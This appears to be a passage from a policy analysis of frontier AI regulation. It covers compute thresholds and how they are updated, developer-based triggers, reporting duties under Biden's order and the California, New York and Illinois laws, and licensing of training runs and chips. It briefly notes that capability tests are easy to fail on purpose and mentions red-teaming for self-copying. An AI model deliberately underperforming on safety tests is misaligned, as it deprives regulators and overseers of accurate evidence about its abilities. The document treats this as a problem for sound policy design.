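By 2030 the lowered threshold would cover any developer with $56,000 to spend on a training run, including university groups and small startups. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by 2024. A regulator could hardly examine every new model of that size, and requiring a license for each would be a disproportionate burden in most cases.

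The 2030 figure also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, the slow end of Scharre's range, the lowered threshold would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and a training run at that threshold would cost $460,000. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the threshold would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP and a run would cost less than $500. The extrapolation probably stops being accurate well before 2030, because many methods help small runs less than large ones.

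Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold has to fall. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, if fewer people want to misuse it, or if institutions get better at handling attacks, a model of the same capability poses less risk than before. The threshold could then fall more slowly than the formula suggests, stay where it is or rise.

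A falling threshold must also account for when a model was trained. GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the lowered threshold for early 2026, but OpenAI trained it with 2022 methods, so it is weaker than the models the rule is meant to cover. Lawmakers could avoid covering such models by holding each model to the threshold in force when its training began.

The raised threshold, by contrast, would cover only one company or a few, because it follows the single largest training run. In 2030 it would exempt a model trained with 10^28 FLOP, even though a developer using the methods of early 2024 would have needed about 3.8 × 10^30 FLOP, or 38,000 times the original threshold, to build an equally good one. If the danger depends on what a model can do, it makes little sense to exempt that model because a rival used more compute to train another.

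Holding the threshold steady is a compromise between lowering and raising it. Models trained at a fixed threshold become more capable because their effective compute rises 2.7-fold a year, so the rule gradually stops covering the capabilities it first covered. But the effective compute of the largest models rises almost ninefold a year, so the rule also covers models increasingly far behind the leaders. In 2030, a training run at the threshold would cost $21 million, which would still exclude most universities and small companies.

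A law could impose a light duty to report above a low or falling threshold, and heavier duties above a second threshold that rises with the frontier. This would fit Heim and Koessler's general rule that crude measures should trigger only light duties. However, at some point even reporting becomes too much for the smallest developers.

### Who changes the number, and how

Toner and Fist wanted the regulator to have the authority to update its criteria regularly, in consultation with experts. Both Biden's order and the EU's AI Act combined a fixed numerical threshold with similar authority.

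The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It gave no criteria for updating them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so there was little time to see how well the power to update the conditions worked.

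Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by a law. The article lists algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware confusing, because cheaper computing lets more companies reach the threshold but does not change what a model above it can do. They also say the article omits two reasons they consider crucial, namely a better understanding of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

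The article's stated reason and its aim can also conflict. Algorithmic improvements suggest a lower threshold, while keeping up with the state of the art suggests a higher one, so the Commission could defend lowering the number, raising it or leaving it unchanged. So far it has not changed. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gives the EU figure as 10^25 FLOP in October 2026, compared with 10^26 in California and New York. By then the Act had been in force for 26 months, during which, at Scharre's rate, methods had become 8.5 times as efficient.

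California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, relies on scheduled review. The state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. The department cannot change the threshold itself, so the decision stays with elected lawmakers, who may act slowly or ignore the advice.

Heim and Koessler would have a regulator check its threshold at least every couple of months. How often the regulator checks probably matters less than whether it is willing to change the threshold. At Scharre's rate, algorithmic efficiency improves by about 18 percent in two months and 2.7-fold in a year, well below the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Frequent changes would also make it harder for a developer starting a long training run to know which rules will apply when the run ends.

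A formula would solve that problem. Congress could, for example, write into law that the threshold doubles every seven months, and everyone could work out the number years ahead. But the formula would rely on a forecast, which could be wrong. If Congress had raised a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the rate in Scharre's constant-growth projection, it would have reached 2.4 × 10^27 by late 2026. The largest known training run is about a fifth of that size, so the rule would not apply to any known model.

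Lawmakers can avoid forecasts by tying the threshold to the largest existing model. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at the compute used to train the highest-compute model of the day, or at a tenth of that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version in which a regulator would identify the largest model every three months, and the rule would then apply to every new model with at least a tenth of its compute, which is a fairly wide range. With Grok 4 as the largest known model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to what Fist and colleagues proposed in 2023.

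The regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. One exceptionally large model could also exempt everybody else. If a company trained a model with 10^28 FLOP tomorrow, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and no other known model would reach it. For that reason and others, Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a threshold that moves automatically.

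Defining a threshold in effective compute seems to lower it automatically. A law could set the threshold at the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP with the methods of early 2024, and the number of operations needed to reach it would fall as methods improved. But somebody has to choose the performance measure that determines what counts as equivalent. Heim and Koessler point out that if the measure is loss, effective compute is no better a guide to risk than training compute, though it appears to be better. If the measure is a set of capability tests, the results may jump suddenly and companies can manipulate them. With either measure, nobody knows a model's effective compute for certain until after training.

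Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed using loss more directly. Each laboratory would commit not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit needs no correction for better pre-training methods, because loss measures their result. Kaplan values loss as a research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

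### How many models the thresholds cover

The choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the largest model also determines how much work the regulator has. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the numbers in three steps. It projects the world's total AI compute, which it expects to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It then assumes that 40 percent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. Finally, it divides the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. These are the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

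| | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In 2028 alone, 48 new models would pass 10^25 FLOP and 34 would pass 10^26, but only about 15 would be within a factor of ten of the largest model. That last number would stay steady, so a regulator with a small staff could plan for it. The paper leaves open whether a threshold set relative to the largest model is better, since that depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from how close it is to the leading models.

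The method's intervals contain all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. That is a fairly weak test, because the forecast's proportions come from the same years. The forecast's database also includes only notable models, so the true number of smaller models is probably higher. But the assumption that 40 percent of AI compute goes into training released models now looks high, given how little of their budgets companies seem to spend on final runs. The median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. So far none is known, though the forecast's interval starts at zero.

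The steady count of models within a factor of ten of the largest also depends on the largest model's training compute continuing to grow. The paper's figure for 2024 is 31 models, about twice as many as in later years, because it treats GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as that year's largest model. GPT-4o used slightly less compute than the largest model of 2023, so other developers had time to catch up. No known training run has exceeded Grok 4's compute since July 2025, so other developers may be catching up again.

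The level of the threshold is now in political dispute in Washington. Anthropic has drafted a federal safety bill that classifies models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP. He also said the costs could give well-funded laboratories an advantage over smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

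Sacks is partly right. By Scharre's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $8 million in early 2026 and will cost $3 million in 2029, which many startups can afford. But his comparison with leading models is doubtful. The largest known run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of his figure, and Anthropic disclosed four days after his remarks that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would miss those models, while one of 10^25 could cover some or all of them. Lawmakers who want to spare startups could keep the compute threshold low and add a second condition, such as a minimum for the developer's revenue or spending.

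### Tested capabilities as the trigger

If the concern is what a model can do, a law could impose duties on any model that shows certain abilities in tests, however little compute its developer used. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops discussed this option, using either general benchmarks or tests for specific dangerous abilities. They also discussed other criteria, such as a model's cost in money or energy and how widely people use it.

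Capability tests require a trained model, their results can change with the wording of the questions, and they are easy to fail on purpose. Researchers do not agree on which tests to use. Heim and Koessler count at least three competing benchmarks for mathematics alone, and the first paper on testing for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old when they wrote. Thorough tests take a lot of work, and an outsider may have to repeat the tests to verify the results.

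Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if it becomes subject to the law only when it finds one. The public now learns about the risks of advanced models largely from developers' own research, so a law that discouraged such research could do real harm. The two authors also think that one of the main purposes of regulation, for now, is to find out which abilities are dangerous, so it makes little sense for the law to apply only once that is known.

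These objections are much weaker if tests come after a compute threshold has brought the developer under the law, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Tests could also bring in models that a compute threshold misses. The AI Act allows the Commission to classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of its users and the quality of its training data.

Toner and Fist describe two other options for lawmakers. They can start with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and use further criteria to add models it misses, or they can start with a broad definition and let companies exempt themselves. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act takes the broad approach. It makes many companies potentially liable for their users' copyright violations, but protects those that show they have acted responsibly, for example by removing material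 when the copyright owner complains. A broad definition suits a government that worries more about missing a dangerous model than about creating extra paperwork.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large AI developers as companies, rather than using models as the trigger. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it represents only his and Ramakrishnan's views.

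They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor guide to how capable or dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, and was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Dozens of such models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. Industry observers also estimated that post-training had grown from about 1 percent of total training compute to between 10 and 20 percent.

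The total compute used to train a model is getting harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts and how to treat models that keep learning while customers use them. If a model above the threshold discovers a better design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model with much less compute, lawmakers also have to decide whether the new model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe that lawmakers could answer these questions, but that states would answer them differently and companies would exploit the details.

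They also argue that some risks are not specific to any one model. A spy could steal a company's training methods, or an employee could sabotage its security systems. They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A mistake at a bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of American financial regulation applies to firms according to their size and other characteristics.

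As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Unlike with a compute threshold, a company could not avoid coverage by training more efficiently. Anthropic's spending is many times the $1 billion threshold, so it would be covered even if every one of its models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

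Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that such a trigger would need less frequent updates, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models. Recent figures do not support this for budgets. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's spending on computing rose roughly 90-fold between 2023 and 2026, while the largest known training run grew only about tenfold. A dollar limit would therefore also become outdated, but with less harm, because it would cover more companies over time and still include the leading ones.

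A company might split its research among several subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests for common control in banking law. Such a split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. Defining which spending counts may be a bigger problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text refers to models whose reasoning is "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and companies could argue at length over which projects that includes.

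Lawmakers can also combine the two triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible intermediate step to pass a law that would apply to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but would then regulate the company's activities as a whole. California's Senate Bill 53 partly follows this approach. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue condition protects startups, but the compute threshold would still exempt a large company whose models all stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

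The most serious objection to regulating only large developers is that small ones may eventually build dangerous models. By Scharre's figures, matching a 10^26 model of early 2024 will cost $790,000 in early 2028, less than a thousandth of the $1 billion limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this objection. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build such models, separate rules might cover them. Otherwise the government might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

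## Reporting, registration and customer checks

Lawmakers have to decide what a rule requires as well as what triggers it. The lightest requirements give the government information and leave the company free to build and release its model. The CNAS researchers wanted such rules early, and American lawmakers have since adopted similar ones.

### What each duty lets a government do

A reporting requirement obliges a company to tell the government about a model. The government can fine a company that stays silent or lies, but if an honest report contains something alarming, officials need authority from another law to intervene.

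Registration makes it illegal to operate without being on an official list. Officials can act against anyone who operates unregistered, but they have to accept any developer who files complete paperwork, even if they are worried about its model.

A know-your-customer rule (the term comes from banking) requires companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who use very large amounts of it. The companies may also have to give those customers' names to the government. The government then has a source of information besides the developer and may notice an unreported training run.

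Officials can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. A registry would work much like a license if officials required test results and rejected unsatisfactory filings.

### The CNAS case for visibility

Fist and colleagues wanted oversight to begin before a model exists, because a trained model is easy to copy and steal. Their July 2023 comment asked the federal government to work with data center operators on a "transparent chain of frontier model provenance", meaning a record of where each model came from. The government would track the data centers able to train frontier models efficiently, which would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check customers who use large amounts of compute.

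Customer checks had a precedent in Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. Fist and colleagues called their version less ambitious, since it would cover only the high-end computing that frontier models need, and therefore far less than 1 percent of cloud users. They suggested a separate threshold for it, in FLOP per second instead of total FLOP. That makes sense for a provider, which knows how fast a cluster is when it signs the contract but may not know how long the customer will run it.

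Three months later, Toner and Fist called measures to give the government more information about frontier AI "shovel-ready", and took up a proposal for one such measure, a registry of large models. Just as American corporations have to register in the states where they do business, developers would have to register a large model before anyone could legally use, sell or buy it. This would give legitimate developers a reason to register.

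The developer would tell the regulator how much compute the model takes and give key facts about its training data and design, such as the number of parameters. It would also submit benchmark scores, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and a description of how it manages risk and protects the model. The regulator would decide what to publish. Toner and Fist warned that publishing everything could show rivals how a company designs its models and hackers how it protects them.

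They had three reasons for putting information-gathering before stricter rules. Nobody had yet developed mature practices for managing the risks of frontier models, so a law could not simply require companies to follow them. Government agencies had too few people who understood the technology. Heavy requirements would also push developers to look for ways to build systems outside the rules.

Requirements for security against theft were closest to ready, since standards from other kinds of software already applied. Mandatory safety tests were further off because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report the tests they were already doing, and that regulators turn the best of these into requirements over time. The office running the registry could be a "seed crystal" around which more expertise would grow.

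This is a good argument for the order of the steps, but it leaves open when the government should take the next one. A report that reveals a dangerous model does little good if officials have no power to act on it.

### The order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), made much of this a legal duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defense. Companies that were developing a model above 10^26 operations, or intended to, had to tell the government about:

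- current and planned training, and how they protected it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, including tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

The threshold, about five times GPT-4's compute, reflected what Scharre calls "the absence of information" about larger models. That is a reasonable basis for requiring reports, because they give the government the missing information.

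Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The order set this second threshold at a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A cluster of that size running at 40 percent of its top speed would complete 10^26 operations in 29 days.

A cluster of 30,000 H100s falls below the speed threshold but can still perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days, a normal length for a frontier training run. Leaving out smaller clusters mattered little for American developers, who would still have had to report the model. It mattered more for the order's customer checks, which applied only to foreign customers. Cloud providers would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above the speed threshold. A foreign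 company could therefore have trained a model above the compute threshold on a 30,000-chip cluster without triggering a report.

Fist and colleagues had wanted checks on all large customers. The order covered fewer of these customers, but it also called for rules on foreign resellers of American cloud services. The resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign account holder, even one who only wanted to host a small website, using a name, an address, a means of payment and IP addresses.

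### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also handles export controls, began with a single mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

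Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had trained a model above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the speed threshold, or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting. Among other technical points, the proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counted as two operations, so that companies would not get totals that differed by a factor of two.

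In the bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. The proposal focuses on whether makers of weapons and security software could rely on the models, because its legal authority came from a defense law.

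The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range suggests the government knew little even after a mandatory survey, unless the bureau was being vague to protect confidential answers. The bureau expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours of work a year.

### Objections and replies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, replied that 5,000 hours was too low. A report would need input from the people who run the data centers, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand, and from their lawyers. The Chamber asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones.

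It also calculated that the estimate allowed each company at most 333 hours a year, but that figure is the minimum, found by dividing the total among 15 companies. With five companies, each would have 1,000 hours. Even if the true burden were three times the lower figure, it would take about half a year of one employee's time, at a company able to spend more than $100 million on a training run. A 100-day run could also begin and end between two annual reports, so the government might hear of the model only after its release.

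Two of the Chamber's other requests were easier to grant. It asked whether companies had to keep reporting a cluster they had already reported, and it wanted the reports kept confidential. The proposal largely covered both. A company could state that nothing had changed, and the Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense.

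The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* argued that it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" an open-source model, because these projects often have many informal contributors in several countries. Having to track this could discourage people from taking part. The problem seems remote for most projects, because they could not afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A company that can pay for one knows who trained the model, and if it has published the weights, it can say so. A group of universities sharing a public supercomputer would be a harder case, and the proposal's definition of a company included academic institutions.

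The Center's main complaint, a common one, was that compute is a poor measure of risk. It wanted thresholds based on a model's performance, as in draft guidelines from another part of the same department. But a performance threshold cannot require a company to report a training run that it is still planning. LawAI, a legal research institute commenting on a draft policy report for California, also preferred compute thresholds for now, provided lawmakers can update them quickly and easily. The Center was right, though, that compute thresholds can miss strong models, as those of 2026 have shown.

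Both groups accepted that the government should collect information but disagreed about how often and from whom. Although two comments are a small sample, they lend some support to Toner and Fist's view that reporting was the least contentious place to start.

The federal reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Because companies' answers were confidential, outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned from them. Fist and colleagues had asked Congress to create a regulator, which a new president could not have abolished by executive order.

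Federal oversight has since returned in a weaker form. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as a plan to vet advanced models for national security risks 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls the oversight voluntary and notes that it does not include licensing.

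### The laws that replaced it

State legislatures and the European Union now impose the binding duties. California passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315.

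| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | 72 hours | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

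The European reporting duty is the closest to the one in Biden's order. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model during training.

The three state laws are similar because the later ones borrow heavily from California's. California's SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from the AI law archive AGORA, distinguishes "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, from "large frontier developers", who also meet the revenue test. That test includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

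Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic risk.

A large developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as one in which a model gave expert help with a biological weapon. About every three months, the company sends the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. Only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it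 does not apply to a smaller company that ignores its reporting duties.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Toner and Fist also recommended this approach, but they had different information in mind. SB 53 tells the public more about how companies say they manage risk. It does not require developers to disclose a model's training compute, number of parameters or training data, all of which Toner and Fist listed, or to give notice of a planned training run. The state therefore learns less about what companies are building.

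The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, or if another part of the definition applies. Theft was a central concern of the CNAS comment, and to prevent harm from a stolen model, a government would need to know about the theft before any harm occurs.

New York's law comes closest to a registry. The amendment, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but contains no technical description of any model. The law lets officials add reporting requirements later.

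A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company in the category, though other penalties may apply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum fines for other violations to a tenth of their original level. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

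Illinois has a similar filing requirement and the same maximum fines. Its main addition is an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the law, then publish the report with sensitive parts removed (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to verification.

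The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate barred auditors from having a financial interest in the company and barred the company from making their pay depend on the result. Fist and colleagues recommended the same safeguard for outside evaluators in 2023. An Illinois auditor, however, checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company that sets a weak standard in its framework and meets it can pass the audit.

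Neither California's law nor New York's places any duty on companies that rent out computing power. The laws also omit the customer checks and data center tracking that were central to the CNAS comment. They require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but set no minimum security standard, so each company decides its own level of protection.

### Models trained with less than 10^26 operations

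The three state laws largely do not cover frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. All three count the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, as well as the original training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, so this gap is already important.

The duties a developer avoids under California's law depend on what other models it has trained. Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and five with 8 × 10^25. The first model makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only that model. It can release the other five without a transparency report. If one of them causes a disaster, the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report it. Without the first model, the company would have no duties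 under the law, even if the other five were the best in the world.

Companies that build on another developer's model can also avoid reporting. A developer might take an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The model's total is above the threshold, but California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. This protects small firms and hobbyists who fine-tune large open-weight models, which addresses part of the concern about open-source projects, but it also leaves nobody responsible for reporting the new model.

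California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. They did not mention that leading companies' best models might fall below the threshold.

The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP triggers a notification to the EU but nothing in California, New York or Illinois. A US state could learn about the model if the developer voluntarily published information about it, as the largest companies already do, but the state could not require this.

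Under the intermediate step in the Carnegie Endowment paper, one model above 10^26 would bring the whole company under the law, which would close part of the gap. California's whistleblower protections already work much this way. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below the threshold, while the company has to report incidents only for models above it.

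## Licensing the training and deployment of frontier models

A reporting law would let a developer release even a dangerous model once it had reported it, whereas a licensing law would require permission, which could be refused. CNAS researchers have proposed two plans that require permission. In July 2023, Fist and colleagues proposed that a regulator license frontier models and, if possible, the training runs that produce them. In September 2024, Scharre proposed that governments decide who could obtain and use AI chips.

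### The July 2023 plan

Fist and colleagues asked Congress to create a federal regulator solely for frontier AI. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so if each existing agency regulated models for its own field, several would oversee the same training run. A single body could build up enough technical staff to follow a model from training to everyday use. It would have the power to demand information from developers and would focus on risks to society as a whole. Existing agencies would keep their authority over particular uses of AI, such as lending and hiring.

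The licensing proposal is three paragraphs long and gives no deadlines, fees or right of appeal. The regulator would license the deployment of frontier models and "ideally" their development too, partly because it is hard to say when deployment begins. Developers often let outside workers use a model late in training to rate its answers, and may keep updating it after release. Thieves or employees can also leak a model that its developer never deployed.

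The authors thought the simplest rule for development was to require a license before any training run above a compute threshold. To get one, the developer would have to show that it met safety standards, for example by thoroughly assessing the model's risks and having outsiders evaluate the model.

The risk assessment would include test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the model safe to release. It would also take into account what people can already do with other models, since another model with the same abilities may add little risk. The outside evaluators would need at least direct access to the model's outputs, and possibly permission to fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary use does not.

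Most of these standards did not exist yet. Policymakers were to start developing them, but technical experts, including AI developers, would do much of the work. The authors suggested beginning with the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

Two other measures would support the licenses. The first is liability. A developer knows more about its model than a regulator does, and liability for damage gives it a reason to use that knowledge. But existing law may not work well when a model acts with little supervision, when the user who caused the harm cannot pay, or when there is no agreed standard of reasonable care. The authors asked Congress to consider alternatives, including strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was not at fault, and a compensation fund paid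 for by the industry.

The second is procurement. The government could refuse to buy from AI companies that fall short of minimum standards. Companies that want federal contracts would then adopt the standards without a law requiring it, but others could ignore them.

### Licensed access to chips

Thirty-two countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons, which Scharre's essay attributes to international institutions and controls on weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The essay proposes similar controls for AI, applied to advanced chips. Only authorized computing providers could acquire these chips in large numbers, and only "licensed, trusted AI companies" could use them to train the most capable models.

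Scharre thought that a handful of countries could set this up. Factories in Taiwan made the most advanced chips, using technology from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. These countries could agree to sell chips only to countries that keep track of them, know who uses them, and make sure companies train and deploy models safely. This would address a weakness of a purely American license, which a developer might avoid by training abroad.

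The nuclear comparison becomes less accurate over time. In Scharre's projections, the compute needed for a given AI capability halves every 8.4 months, so a country or company with a modest stock of chips can do more with it each year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. Chips also have far more uses than weapons-grade uranium, so a government has to separate a few dangerous uses from a very large number of ordinary ones.

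### One developer under both plans

Suppose a company plans to rent chips to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the company needs about 58,000 chips.

Under the 2023 plan, the run is more than three times the threshold of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP that Fist and colleagues suggested, so the company applies to the regulator before training, with a risk assessment, a security plan and an agreement with outside evaluators. The data center, which the government already tracks, checks who the customer is. After training, the evaluators test the model and the company applies for permission to deploy it. If the tests show that the model gives real help with biological weapons, the regulator can refuse, but the company still has the model and must protect it from theft.

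Under Scharre's plan, the data center needs authorization before it can buy 58,000 advanced chips. The company then needs a license to use them for a training run of this size. Because the license appears to depend on whether the company is trustworthy, one license might cover several models. Scharre wants countries to ensure safe deployment but does not describe a separate license for it.

The plans differ most when the company has no license. Under the first plan, the company breaks the law by training the model, and the government has to detect it. Under the second, no authorized provider will rent it the chips. It could look for a tenth as many chips elsewhere and train for 1,000 days, but by then models trained with better methods would be far more capable. CNAS researchers have also raised the idea of building license enforcement into the chips.

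Neither plan would cover the same capability for long. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, a second company could match the model 17 months later with 5 × 10^25 operations. If the threshold had not moved, this company would not need a license to train. Scharre's plan might still cover the company, whose training run would need about 14,500 chips for 100 days, but the essay does not specify how many chips count as a large number.

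Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, combined the two approaches in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it. A simpler version would require only a deployment license, which the regulator would refuse if the developer had trained the model carelessly. But someone might already have stolen the model by then, so Smith wanted requirements at all three stages.

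### The argument for permission first

The argument common to these plans has three premises:

1. Future frontier models may help people cause severe harm.
2. Nobody can reliably tell before training which dangerous abilities a model will have.
3. Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been released or stolen.

The government should therefore decide before a company trains or releases such a model, because punishing the company afterward will not undo the damage.

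The evidence for the first premise is stronger than it was in 2023. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, cites a test of practical problem-solving in a virology laboratory, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts who took it. Most virologists surveyed had not expected an AI model to beat a top team until after 2030. Anthropic also reported that a user with little technical skill had used its model Claude to develop malware that normally takes more expertise. A high score on a virology test makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a novice could make a weapon, though it does not show that one can.

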